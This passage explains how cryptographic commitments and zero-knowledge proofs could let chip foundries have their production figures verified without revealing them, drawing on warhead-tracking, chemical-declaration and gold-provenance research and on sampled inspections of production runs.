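Chipmakers could use the same kind of escrow with a time limit. A foundry would commit to its complete production records every month and open them two years later, when the yield data had lost most of its commercial value. This would be too late to stop a diversion, but the foundry would know that the verifier would eventually compare its figures with everyone else's. The foundry could start before governments had agreed on a treaty, since the commitments reveal nothing until someone opens them. A foundry could commit to false records, so the verifier would also need some physical evidence from the time.

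Perry's design follows individual warheads. Each has a "passport" containing a chain of commitments. A new commitment is added whenever staff move, repair or dismantle the warhead. A zero-knowledge proof shows that each update follows the treaty's rules, for example that a journey took a plausible time. At agreed intervals, the other country can ask to see selected details, such as a location. The researchers showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

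In their tests, one cloud computer needed about 37 minutes to prepare each proof, and the other side could check it in less than 25 milliseconds. A foundry could produce enough proofs if it tracked wafers in batches. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC finished about 400,000 wafers on its 3-nanometre process in the last quarter of 2025. Tracking them in standard carriers of 25, with ten updates per carrier, would take 160,000 proofs, which about 46 such computers could produce in a quarter.

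The two countries also don't have to trust the same cryptography. Each record passes through both an American and a Russian hash function, and someone would have to break both to alter it undetected. An agreement with China could add a Chinese hash function in the same way.

Neither design solves the bookkeeping problems common in chemical declarations. Vestergaard, McAllister and colleagues (2025) found in *MATCH 2.0* that mismatches between exports and imports often come from misplaced decimal points and wrong chemical identification numbers. Some governments count export permits, including those for shipments that companies later cancelled. If chip records were as untidy, an encrypted test would keep returning "fail" without giving a reason.

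Their remedy is a shared ledger in which the two companies in a sale see a discrepancy before their governments report it. The companies can add a correction but cannot delete the original entry. The team developed the ledger with advice from 23 organisations, including the OPCW, but tested it only on fictional countries and companies. A foundry and a packaging firm could use such a ledger to correct honest mistakes before committing to their figures, though the verifier should keep commitments to the original entries in case a correction is dishonest.

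### Has a chipmaker tried it?

No chipmaker is publicly known to have reconciled its production figures using secure computation. Recent research on the chip industry applies these methods to designs. *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (2026) presents a way for a supplier to prove that a secret circuit does what a public specification requires. *BlindMarket* (2026) lets a buyer check a block of circuitry before the seller reveals it, and records its later movements on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to alter. Neither method would show how many chips a factory made.

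Ilhan and colleagues recommend neutral verification bodies and ways of sharing manufacturing data without exposing it, but their aim is to detect tampering. SEMI's *Silicon Provenance* reports on an industry proposal to keep a secure, unchangeable record of every major step from wafer fabrication to distribution, partly to keep out counterfeits. A verifier could ask for commitments to such records, but they would still come from the manufacturer.

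The nearest commercial equivalent is OreProof, which lets a refiner prove that its gold comes from an approved place and is pure enough without revealing its suppliers, yields or prices. OreProof uses commitments and zero-knowledge proofs, and outsiders could not read or directly calculate any of the four kinds of secret that the researchers examined. In a comparison version with open records, they could work out three of the four. But Hrabar and colleagues have run OreProof only on a test network, and it does not check whether any gold went missing.

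According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, companies once kept track of sensitive chips by sending employees to watch a production run, follow the chips to their destination and account for every sealed crate. This was expensive and open to abuse, and would be hard to repeat for millions of chips. With encrypted records, a verifier could send people to watch only a random sample of production runs, and the foundry would have to commit to its figures for every run before learning which runs they had watched.
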